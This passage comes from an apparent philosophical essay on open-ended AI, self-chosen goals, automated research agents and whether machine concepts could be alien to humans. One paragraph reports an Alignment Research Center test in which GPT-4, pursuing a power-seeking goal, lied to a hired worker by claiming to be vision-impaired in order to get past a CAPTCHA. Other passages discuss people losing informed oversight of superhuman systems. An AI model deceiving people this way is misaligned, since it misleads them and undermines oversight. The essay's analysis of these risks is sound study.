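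People still chose what kinds of terrain POET could generate, and POET will run out of new problems once its agents can cross all that terrain. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world, met a similar limit. It had 25 billion possible task variants, and its training program favoured those it could learn the most from, which is similar to using learning progress. After about a month of training, AdA still began to gain new abilities more slowly, because the tasks and its network were both too limited. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as the environment, which would supply a far larger and ever-growing range of tasks.

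They also suggest letting a language model judge which tasks are interesting. Such a model has learned from human writing what people find interesting, so it would tend to steer the machine towards things people care about. In a system built this way, premise 2 could be true but would give little support to premise 3, at least at first.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues call a system "open-ended" if its output stays both novel and learnable for some observer. The observer studies the outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the outputs up to $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over any randomness in the outputs.

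The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

So if the observer stops studying at any point, harder surprises always lie ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, studying more of the past always makes the next output easier to predict.

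Static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something meets both conditions also depends on the observer. A mouse shown a series of new aircraft designs would find them novel but learn nothing. A student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by them and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject might understand every design and find none of them new.

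By this definition, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was open-ended for human players while it trained. It kept finding ways to win that experts did not expect, and players could improve by studying them. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for anyone able to model that text, though they allowed that regular retraining, or new material in the model's input, might make it open-ended.

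Taken literally, the second condition is very strict, because every extra output has to help with every later one, and people forget things. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, they forget old articles as they read new ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Wikipedia is then no longer open-ended for that reader, even though its content hasn't changed.

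The same could happen to everyone who watches a superhuman machine. With more memory than people have, it might go on learning from its own output long after they had stopped learning from it. They could then no longer oversee it in an informed way. In terms of the earlier example, their error would stay at 0.9, as it does for static, so anyone who judged the machine only by trying to predict it could not tell whether it was brilliant or broken.

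People who cannot follow a system's ideas might have other ways to judge them. A spectator who cannot follow a Go program's moves can still see who won, and software can check a formal proof line by line even if no mathematician sees the point of it. Being unable to follow the ideas is a bigger problem for questions with no such test, like whether a new economic policy will look wise in thirty years.

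Open-ended systems are also hard to steer because they often have no well-defined objective for people to adjust and are unpredictable by design. A system left to search all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues say that any open-ended system worth building must, at a minimum, teach its observers as it goes. They consider directing such a system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness an unsolved problem.

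They also argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They think a fixed collection of data is unlikely to teach a machine how to keep making discoveries, because people seldom record how ideas developed. If they are right, that gives premise 2 some support, since a superhuman machine would have to keep finding new things to learn. But AlphaGo met their definition of open-endedness even though its only goal, winning at Go, never changed, so an open-ended machine does not have to choose its own ultimate goal.

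### Does generality require goals of one's own?

Some researchers think generality does require this. Andrea Roli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a truly general AI would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, compares their view with Legg and Hutter's definition and one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Those two definitions require an agent to achieve many kinds of goals but don't specify where the goals come from.

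There is something right in the Roli group's view. Suppose a hospital asks a system to cut its waiting times. The system has to decide whether to look into staffing, bookings or slow discharges, and learn about whichever seems to matter. It also has to realise that turning patients away would not count. A system that needed a person to specify each of these steps would hardly be general. But it can do all this without ever deciding for itself that waiting times are worth cutting. So generality seems to require choosing intermediate goals, and with them much of what to learn, while the final goal can come from someone else. (Whether a machine would revise a final goal that people gave it is a separate question.)

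Common definitions of an AI agent fit this reading. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to operate without outside guidance, while goal-directed behaviour includes forming objectives as well as achieving them. They quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which the model keeps control over how it accomplishes a task. Neither definition requires an agent to decide which tasks are worth doing.

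Calderonio goes further and doubts that machines have any purposes of their own. He imagines an automatic car factory that does nothing until a person presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to work without it. Nobody planned the new design, but Calderonio holds that the robots only executed a program that already allowed for this. Living things, by contrast, can decline to respond to an input.

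Calderonio is mainly concerned with who is responsible for what a machine does, and his argument may work better for that question than as a limit on what machines might choose. A machine that somebody started once could go on picking subjects for years. Calderonio's real example shows how much a machine can do after someone starts it. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, testers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. It needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the testers nudged it towards hiring a person online to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. After the testers prompted it again to reason, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. The testers had given it several hints, but nobody had told it to lie.

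A system given a vaguer goal has to decide more for itself. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes "goal alignment", whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from "value alignment", whether it holds principles that keep its conduct reasonable when its objectives are unclear or conflict. He also expects that some agents will pursue their own objectives.

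Premise 2 therefore depends on how people build the machine and what they ask it to do, as well as on its generality. A loose instruction such as "work on whatever seems most promising" would leave the machine a lot of choice.

### What research agents choose for themselves

AI companies now give much of their own research work to agents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October agents still struggled to plan experiments, according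 to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The AI would identify the problem itself only at level 5, where it would also devise, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic found no area of the work at that level.

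The rating method leaves room for error because Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude investigated how much of the work AI was doing. Separate copies of Claude then assigned the levels, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents designed every experiment, though people chose the question and the scoring. The question was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap each team closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The result did not carry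 over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested smaller choices. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off on a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Answers from the company's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and those from its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. These results show improvement at choosing the next step within an investigation, but they don't show that the models choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had gone wrong. Anthropic still reported a wide gap between Claude and people on the much larger decision of what to investigate.

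Outside evidence points the same way, with a reservation. METR studied Anthropic's research until late October and found that staff used the models mainly as assistants, with signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report, and it took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In Anthropic's own workplace study, agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, as reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

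The AI Scientist comes closer to choosing its own problems, although people chose the field it works in. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes it as a system that thinks up research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. It can start from code that people wrote for a particular topic, or work without such a template and search more widely. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions.

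OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* describes this as a system that would generate research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

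## What would make an idea alien, and whether one could be beyond human understanding

A machine that picks its own research questions might one day report an answer that nobody understands. The answer might be too long to follow, rely on a new word, or have no equivalent in any human language, and these are very different problems. In premise 3, an alien idea is one that people do not have and cannot readily express in their own concepts, so an idea can be more or less alien.

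### From surprising to alien

The least alien ideas on the scale are surprising conclusions in familiar terms, such as the claim in the lifespan case that migrating birds were killing people. New concepts that people can learn are a little more alien. Cappelen and Dever mention mass as physicists have used the word since Einstein, which may not be wholly expressible in the language of earlier physics. A kettle of water has very slightly more mass when hot than when cold, because the extra energy counts towards its mass. Newton's concept of mass didn't allow for this, but physics students now learn the newer concept without much trouble.

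Other concepts are easy to define but awkward to use. Nelson Goodman invented one called "grue" for a puzzle about induction. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has. If the date is 1 January 2030, an emerald in a jeweller's window today is grue, and so is a sapphire that a miner first digs up in 2031. Anyone can follow the definition, but after that date nobody could tell whether a stone was grue just by looking at it. A machine might use a similar concept with four hundred clauses in its definition instead of two. The philosopher Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, allows that some concepts like this may be too strange for people to learn in practice.

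The unknown factor in the lifespan case might be one of these. People would at least know that it was a category, because engineers designed the system to sort things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could try to learn the category from examples, or settle for the most similar category they already have.

In all these cases the machine's concept still works as a predicate. In "Socrates is wise", the name "Socrates" picks out a person and the predicate "is wise" attributes a property to him. Some representations may not divide into names and predicates. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making machine that can redesign its methods as it finds better ways to represent a place. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to people, and a geometry that breaks the rules they learned at school. It stops representing spatial, temporal and political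 relations separately, and the meaning of each symbol comes to depend on all the others. Eventually people can no longer recognise the results as maps.

A language could also state ordinary facts without names or predicates. Eklund describes an example from the philosopher Agustín Rayo that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The claim that it is raining in Oslo is true in some of these worlds and false in others, so the set of worlds where it is true can stand for the claim. In Rayo's language, strings of symbols correspond to such sets, but no symbol refers to Oslo or describes anything as rainy. Map coordinates are a bit like this, since "52.5° north, 13.4° east" picks out Berlin although neither half names or describes the city.

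Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, imagines an explorer who lives among aliens with advanced technology and a language that has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. She learns their language and teaches some of them hers. They learn when to use each sentence, but they cannot believe that any sentence in her language is ever true, because they find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties.

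An idea would be stranger still if its content had no truth conditions, meaning that nothing about the world would make it true or false. "Ouch" is a human example, since it expresses pain without claiming anything. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's output, if it means anything, might express a constraint on probabilities, which would be more like the instruction "treat rain as twice as likely as snow" than a claim about the weather. Eklund does not find that very strange, because some philosophers already think human moral talk expresses attitudes rather than stating facts. He thinks a more alien language would describe the world, as statements do, but be used with some aim other than truth.

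Eklund borrows an illustration from the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. An Earthling tells a Martian that noun phrases refer to things and combine with verb phrases to make sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences must combine with some further kind of unit to make something that relates to the world in a third way, and so on without end. The Earthling protests that human languages stop at sentences. Eklund thinks it is a very good question why they do.

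An idea that no human could grasp would be at the top of the scale. Nobody can give an example of one, but Eklund describes a language that no human could speak. It has a separate sentence for every set of possible worlds. The sentences have no parts from which a speaker could work out their meaning, so the speaker would have to know infinitely many unrelated sentences. An English speaker might still be able to translate some of them one at a time, so the example doesn't show that the ideas themselves are beyond human understanding.

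The order of the scale is only rough, because how unusual an idea's structure is doesn't always match how hard the idea is for people. Eklund sorts Cappelen and Dever's cases into three kinds: languages with grue-like predicates, languages whose sentences have unfamiliar kinds of parts, and languages with no true-or-false sentences at all. He prefers not to call the grue-like kind alien, even if nobody could learn it, because its structure is ordinary. *Alien Structure*, Mahant's (2025) review of Eklund's book of the same name, likewise separates the alien from the merely unfamiliar, which people can get to know by studying it.

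By Eklund's standard, predicate logic, which can describe objects and their properties, is alien relative to propositional logic, which treats each simple sentence as a single block. Yet undergraduates who know propositional logic learn predicate logic within a term. For premise 4, an idea's difficulty matters more than its structure. People who can learn a new kind of grammar could still fail to understand a category with a million clauses in its definition.

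### Two doubts about the examples

It is easy to invent something that looks like an alien language, and Eklund has two doubts about what such inventions prove.

He first asks whether they represent anything. With a long enough code book, somebody could match the stains on a wall to sets of possible worlds, but that alone would not make the stains mean anything. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar problem with a character called Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. A friend points out that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever think Alex needs to explain how crystals could give rise to meaning, and that anyone who proposes an alien source of meaning for a machine needs to give a similar explanation. The case for the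 lifespan machine is stronger than the case for the rock, because people can check whether the category it found predicts early deaths.

Eklund also questions whether a language that looks odd expresses anything alien. Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out sentences made up entirely of expressions of one type. "Socrates Plato" and "mortal senile wise" seem to be examples. But speakers could easily use two names side by side to say that both belong to the same person, and a row of predicates to say that something has all of those properties. "Mortal senile wise" would then mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, which is a familiar thought even though the grammar is strange.

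Further examples are unlikely to settle this. If someone presents an alien sentence and explains it in English, the explanation suggests that the sentence was familiar all along. If they can explain it only in the alien language, a sceptic can ask whether it means anything. Eklund does not think this dilemma is a strong argument against alien languages, but it makes them hard to argue for by example. He believes they are possible because he sees no good reason to rule them out. His view lends some support to the word "could" in premise 3.

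A language could also look familiar but have an alien structure. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that people learn to speak with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Language models learn from text by more general methods. Eklund wonders whether a model's English sentences might therefore have a different structure from a person's, or no structure of the usual kind. He stresses that this is speculation, and he sees no reason why a general learner could not pick up human language with exactly the structure it has. He thinks the possibility is more serious for a language that AI systems developed on their own, because we would have no reason to assume it worked like a human one.

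Eklund discusses, without endorsing, the view that whether a language is alien depends on how its users think. On this view, if a machine printed "Socrates Plato" but internally converted it into two names and a relation between them, the language would be only superficially odd. Researchers who accepted this view would have to look inside the machine, because they could not tell from its output alone whether its language was alien.

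### Davidson's argument

Some philosophers think nothing could occupy the top of the scale, because it makes no sense to talk of ideas that people could never translate. The classic argument is in Davidson (1974), *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson first considers a scheme with nothing in common with ours, and argues against it roughly as follows.

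1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if they cannot translate each other's languages.
2. To make sense of a totally alien scheme, we therefore need some way to recognise a language without being able to translate it.
3. The usual proposal is that a language either organises the world (or experience) or fits it.
4. Organising gives us no such test. To organise a closet is to arrange the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in it much as ours does.
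5. Fitting gives us no such test either. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translation.
7. So we cannot make sense of a totally alien scheme.

For step 6, Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test for any theory of truth. To pass, a theory for German must produce statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence. Nobody could write such a statement for a language they could not translate.

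Davidson then considers schemes that differ only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place). Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably just uses the word differently. Davidson argues that interpreters always have to reason like this, because they cannot begin to work out what a speaker means unless they assume that the speaker is right about most things. They can then put any remaining disagreement down to different concepts or to different beliefs, without any evidence that settles which it is. He concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that other speakers had radically different concepts or beliefs. He does not conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because he thinks that if it makes no sense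 to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

Davidson's argument still leaves room for strange ideas. He accepts that relativity theory introduced a new idea of simultaneity, and that one language may have a simple predicate that another cannot match, as long as the speakers have enough in common to make the gap intelligible. The unknown factor in the lifespan case could be a gap of this kind, so his argument counts against only the more extreme cases, such as the map-making machine.

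Davidson considers the objection that a long enough chain of translations might end in a language whose concepts were altogether alien to us. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how English speakers would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told them so, they would start to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian. People who relied on one AI system to explain a more advanced one would have a similar worry, although they could compare the explanations with what the advanced system then did.

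Step 6 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Tarski's test sets a standard for a theory of truth stated in English. It does not obviously follow that a language has no true sentences if English speakers cannot translate it. Eklund has a similar complaint about Davidson's later claim that nobody can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication. As far as Eklund can see, Davidson based this claim only on how familiar languages work.

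Cappelen and Dever make two replies of their own. First, interpreters might see that a creature was sorting objects intelligently without finding any human category that matched how it sorted them. Davidson could say that this is one of the local gaps he already allows, and it is unclear how many local gaps would amount to a general one.

Their second reply, which they consider more important, is that Davidson's method needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, and a machine may have neither. This reply fits AI better, but it weakens premise 3, because a machine with nothing like beliefs might have no ideas in the ordinary sense, alien or otherwise. It could still behave in ways nobody could predict. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might interpret such a machine in terms of their own desires, since they built it to serve them.

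### Minds of limited capacity

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand some truths that other adults can (Edward, 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*). There might also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and they might understand truths that we never could. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books made the same point by comparing us to a dog. Just as a dog cannot understand calculus, people may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics.

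Edward thinks this explains why most people find it natural to believe in such truths, but that it does not answer Davidson. Davidson rejected the natural view by appealing to Tarski, and Nagel never discusses that appeal.

Edward prefers a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child still can't follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow such explanations except in fairly simple positions. The child isn't missing a concept, because the explanation involves only kings, moves and other things the child already understands.

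So a truth can be translatable into someone's language and still be beyond their understanding. As Edward points out, Davidson could hold that every truth can be stated in English and also accept that people will never understand some of them. This makes Davidson's argument much less useful against premise 4. Even if every idea can be translated, a machine might explain its plan in familiar English words without anyone being able to follow it.

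### Are people universal explainers?

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn argued that human thought has permanent limits. Fodor reasoned in 1983 that if a mind's inborn make-up determines which concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it cannot think. Other animals seem to have limits like this, and it would be odd if humans were the only exception.

McGinn applied the idea in 1989 to the question of how brains produce consciousness. People learn about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal how the brain works, and about the brain through their senses, which don't reveal consciousness. He concluded that humans cannot form the concepts needed to understand what connects the two, although a different kind of mind might find nothing mysterious about it.

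But people's failure to solve a problem so far is only weak evidence that they never could. Nagel (1998) considered the same problem and drew the milder conclusion that our present concepts are inadequate and need to develop. In 1600 nobody could have explained how a child got her grandmother's eyes, but the explanation turned out to be well within human understanding.

David Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, denies that there are any such limits. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. Like Hassabis, he draws a comparison with a computer that can run any program. On this view, minds differ only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to add to both. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, a summary of an interview with him, lists among his conclusions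 that we can understand everything in the universe and that there is no categorical difference between us and a superintelligent AI. He is therefore relaxed about premise 2. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence should be free to form its own conjectures. The editor of the volume in which it appears says that several other contributors would consider this proposal dangerous.

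*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that human memory is finite, and that people may be stuck with some built-in categories because they cannot wipe their brains and start again. LeCun raised a similar objection about memory to Hassabis. Limited memory also restricts which theories a mind can hold, so having more of it can make a mind different in kind. Deutsch's answer is that people could augment their memory and speed. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) replies that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence. That may be true of an implant that doubled the size of somebody's brain, but it is not true of a notebook, and notebooks have already helped people understand a great deal.

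In the chess example, the child could use a notebook to check the mate. Suppose the losing side has 30 legal moves at every turn and the winning side has one prepared answer to each. A forced mate in four gives the loser three replies, so there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. If the child wrote them all down and checked one a minute, it would take 450 hours, and the child would then know for certain that the mate worked. But the child might still not understand why. A good player sees that the king is trapped behind its own pawns, and that nearly all the 27,000 defences fail for that one reason.

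Deutsch's analogy with computers is convincing for the checking, which is a mechanical procedure. It is much less clear whether the analogy also covers the good player's insight. The LessWrong post likewise argues that being able to run any program leaves out something important about human understanding.

### Out of reach, or out of time

Nagel, quoted in The Marginalian (2012), distinguishes truths that are out of reach because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations" from truths that are merely beyond humanity's present stage of development. An idea could also fall between these two categories if people could understand it in principle but not within a lifetime. For example, if a machine wrote an explanation 10 million pages long in which every line was clear, someone who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it.

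The risk argument does not depend on there being ideas that humans could never understand. Premise 4 is about whether people can predict, instruct and check a machine, and they have to do these things before it acts. If an engineer has to approve a plan by Friday, being able to understand it after ten years of study doesn't help her. So Deutsch could be completely right about the human mind, and premise 4 would still be true if a machine had ideas faster than people could learn them.

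The distinction affects what people could do about the problem. If they lack only the time to understand an idea, they can slow the machine down, ask it for a shorter explanation, build tools to help them or share the reading. But if 10,000 readers shared the reading, each could approve their thousand pages without anyone noticing that the last page contradicts the first. If an idea were beyond every human mind in principle, more time and more readers would not help, and people could judge it only by its results.

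### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever think people could still achieve something close to communication with a machine whose ideas they cannot translate. One of their methods, bridging, is to find a human idea that corresponds to the machine's idea well enough to be useful.

Sometimes a similar human idea will do. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that two people are unlikely to attach exactly the same sense to a name, but they can still use it to talk to each other. In other cases, a human idea may capture part of the machine's. A description of a painting can tell someone that it shows a woman at a window, although no description conveys everything in the picture. But people who rely on a partial description of a machine's plan may not know what it leaves out, or whether the missing part is the dangerous one.

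When no human idea resembles or overlaps with the machine's idea, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what the machine's idea is used for. For example, "ouch" is neither true nor false, but a listener can treat it as the report "I am in pain", which can be either. The two do not mean the same thing, but the report gives the listener much of what they need. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI system that helps guide the global economy, but whose outputs have an odd content, probability distributions over strategies for playing certain games. People know that the system's job is to guide the economy well, so they could ask how each output contributes to that and look for ideas of their own that play a similar role. This would be harder with a machine that had chosen its own subjects, because people might not know what its ideas were for.

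The other method is integration, in which people adopt the machine's idea as their own. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with an invented word, "gloobish", which people could define as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This definition is easy to give, but it teaches them almost nothing. Someone could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain line of Homer means in Greek, and be no closer to understanding Homer.

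People want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Ordinary speakers do something similar with the word "elm". Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because the word's meaning depends partly on experts who can. It is unclear whether people could borrow a meaning from a machine this way. Cappelen and Dever point out that deferring to someone may involve respecting what they know, and a machine may not know things in the required sense. If the machine's words get their meaning from interactions with other users, people might acquire those words just by working with it for long enough. But if the meaning depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness, and the machine cannot take part in those, acquiring the words could be difficult or impossible.

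Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is more optimistic about borrowing, and argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can represent. If people overheard angels using the word "flurg", they could introduce their own word for whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had already objected that such a word would not represent the thing in the same way as the angels' word does. Richardson replies that people could also stipulate that their word has the relevant structure of the angels' word, but concedes that this might be impossible in practice. On this account, people would still lack one kind of understanding. They would know that their word meant the same as "flurg", but they might be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing it.

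That kind of borrowing might be enough to instruct a machine, but it would not let anyone check it. An engineer could tell a machine never to make the drinking water more gloobish, but even if the machine obeyed her perfectly, she would not know whether the rule protected anybody.

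## Whether the world settles which concepts a mind forms

People would need to borrow words like "gloobish" only if machines formed concepts that people lack. How likely that is depends on how much the world determines which concepts a mind forms. If it determines them almost completely, a machine that learned by itself should arrive at roughly the concepts people have, plus some that people have yet to discover. If many different sets of concepts are possible, the machine's would match ours only through luck or deliberate training.

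### Three reasons to expect divergence

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three reasons why an advanced machine's concepts might diverge from ours. One is that there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people's way reflects their needs and how their brains work. An alien might ignore things that stand out to every human.

Another reason is that the most useful concepts may be strange. A machine built to answer hard scientific questions might need to invent new mathematics to predict well. New concepts take computing time to develop and sometimes to use, which is why nobody calculates a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics. But a good concept can also save time by letting a machine recognise an unfamiliar problem as a case of something it can already solve. Del Rivo expects this computing time to matter less as machines become more capable.

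Finally, the world may be nothing like the way people picture it. If so, and if learning to predict pushes a machine towards the truth, then better machines will have concepts less like human ones. This is in tension with underdetermination, because it implies that the truth favours some concepts over others. Del Rivo illustrates the result with a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which confused concepts give way to human-like ones as systems improve, and then to alien ones beyond human ability.

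He doesn't expect this to happen to every kind of concept.

| Kind of concept | Examples | Would it become alien? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Dog, table, round, this particular person | Unlikely |
| Theoretical | The concepts of fundamental physics and mathematics | Very likely |
| Specialised | A pawn in chess | Likely, because a machine would invent many for activities of its own |

Del Rivo's claim about perceptual concepts covers only machines that have already learned them. He thinks that once a machine can reliably tell dogs from other things, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so further improvement is unlikely to make its concept of a dog stranger. This test favours human concepts, since people decided which animals count as dogs. Concepts in physics, by contrast, have changed a great deal since the ancient Greeks. The concept of a pawn is different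 again, because nobody would think of grouping pieces of wood by how they may move without first having chess.

### Green and grue

More evidence might not resolve underdetermination, as Goodman's word "grue" shows. A thing is grue if it is green and has been observed before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and has not been observed before then. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree only about emeralds not observed before 2030, which would be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second.

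A simplicity prior is one way to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Like Legg and Hutter's weights, it halves a hypothesis's initial credence for each extra bit of length. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 5 bits to state, and "all emeralds are grue" takes 15 because it has to include the definition of grue. The odds in favour of green are then

$$\frac{2^{-5}}{2^{-15}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1$$

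But another learner might have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words. A thing is bleen if it is blue and observed before 2030, or green and not observed before then. This learner finds green the awkward concept, because a thing is green if it is grue and observed before 2030, or bleen and not observed before then. For this learner, "all emeralds are green" takes 15 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 5, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of grue. The two learners could examine a million emeralds together in 2029 and neither would change its mind, because both hypotheses predict each stone equally well.

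New stones would settle the matter quickly after the cut-off date. Suppose each learner allows a 1 percent chance of misjudging a stone's colour. A newly mined emerald that looks green is then 99 times as likely if all emeralds are green as if all are grue. One such stone cuts the second learner's odds in favour of grue to about 10 to 1, and another shifts them to nearly 10 to 1 in favour of green. But until then, the second learner could confidently make plans that depended on finding blue emeralds.

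The way sensors work is one reason to doubt that any machine would start out with grue. A camera responds to the light that a stone reflects. To respond to grue, it would also need a calendar and a record of which stones people had already seen. This argument works well for colours but less well for a concept like "disease", which no sensor detects directly.

### The invariance theorem

There is a limit to how far apart the two learners can be. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result called the invariance theorem. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes the computer $U$ print $x$. For any two computers $U$ and $U'$ that can run every program, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

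$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c$$

The theorem holds because somebody can always write a translator. In the emerald example, the translator could be a 10-bit dictionary that defines green and blue in terms of grue and bleen. The second learner can use any of the first learner's descriptions by putting the dictionary in front of it, which is why "all emeralds are green" takes 10 + 5 = 15 bits. A 5,000-bit catalogue of the world's gemstones would take at most 5,010 bits. Each description needs the dictionary only once, so the extra length is trivial for long descriptions.

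The invariance theorem offers only some reassurance, because its constant is fixed for any one pair of computers but has no upper limit across all pairs. A constant of 100 bits would allow one learner to give a hypothesis about $10^{30}$ times as much initial credence as another. Many hypotheses are also short, and a constant that is small compared with a 5,000-bit catalogue can be much larger than a 5-bit sentence. The theorem also compares only description lengths, so two learners might need the same number of bits to describe everything they have seen and still use different concepts to do it.

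### Minsky's search for simple processes

The case for convergence starts from what minds need and what they can easily find. One of Minsky's two principles, which he called "economics", is that concepts such as thing, cause and goal are the most efficient way for any mind to manage its limited resources. A scene with 50 features, for example, has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that took in each scene as a whole could learn little from experience because it would hardly ever see the same scene twice, whereas one that divides scenes into objects can meet the same object again. If Minsky is right, aliens like Eklund's, who find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties, would be unlikely to evolve even if they are possible.

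His other principle, "sparseness", is that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two tend to be identical. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky set out to explore all possible Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in the basic sense of repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that a machine that counted in a slightly different way would have to be far more complicated, so a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

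Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If somebody declares that 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must be zero. It follows that 4 + 5 equals 3, so a sum can be smaller than either of the numbers in it, and nobody could use such numbers to keep track of sheep. Minsky's explanation is that there are only a few short sets of rules but a vast number of possible systems. Most systems therefore have no short set of rules, and a slightly altered version of a simple system probably won't have one either.

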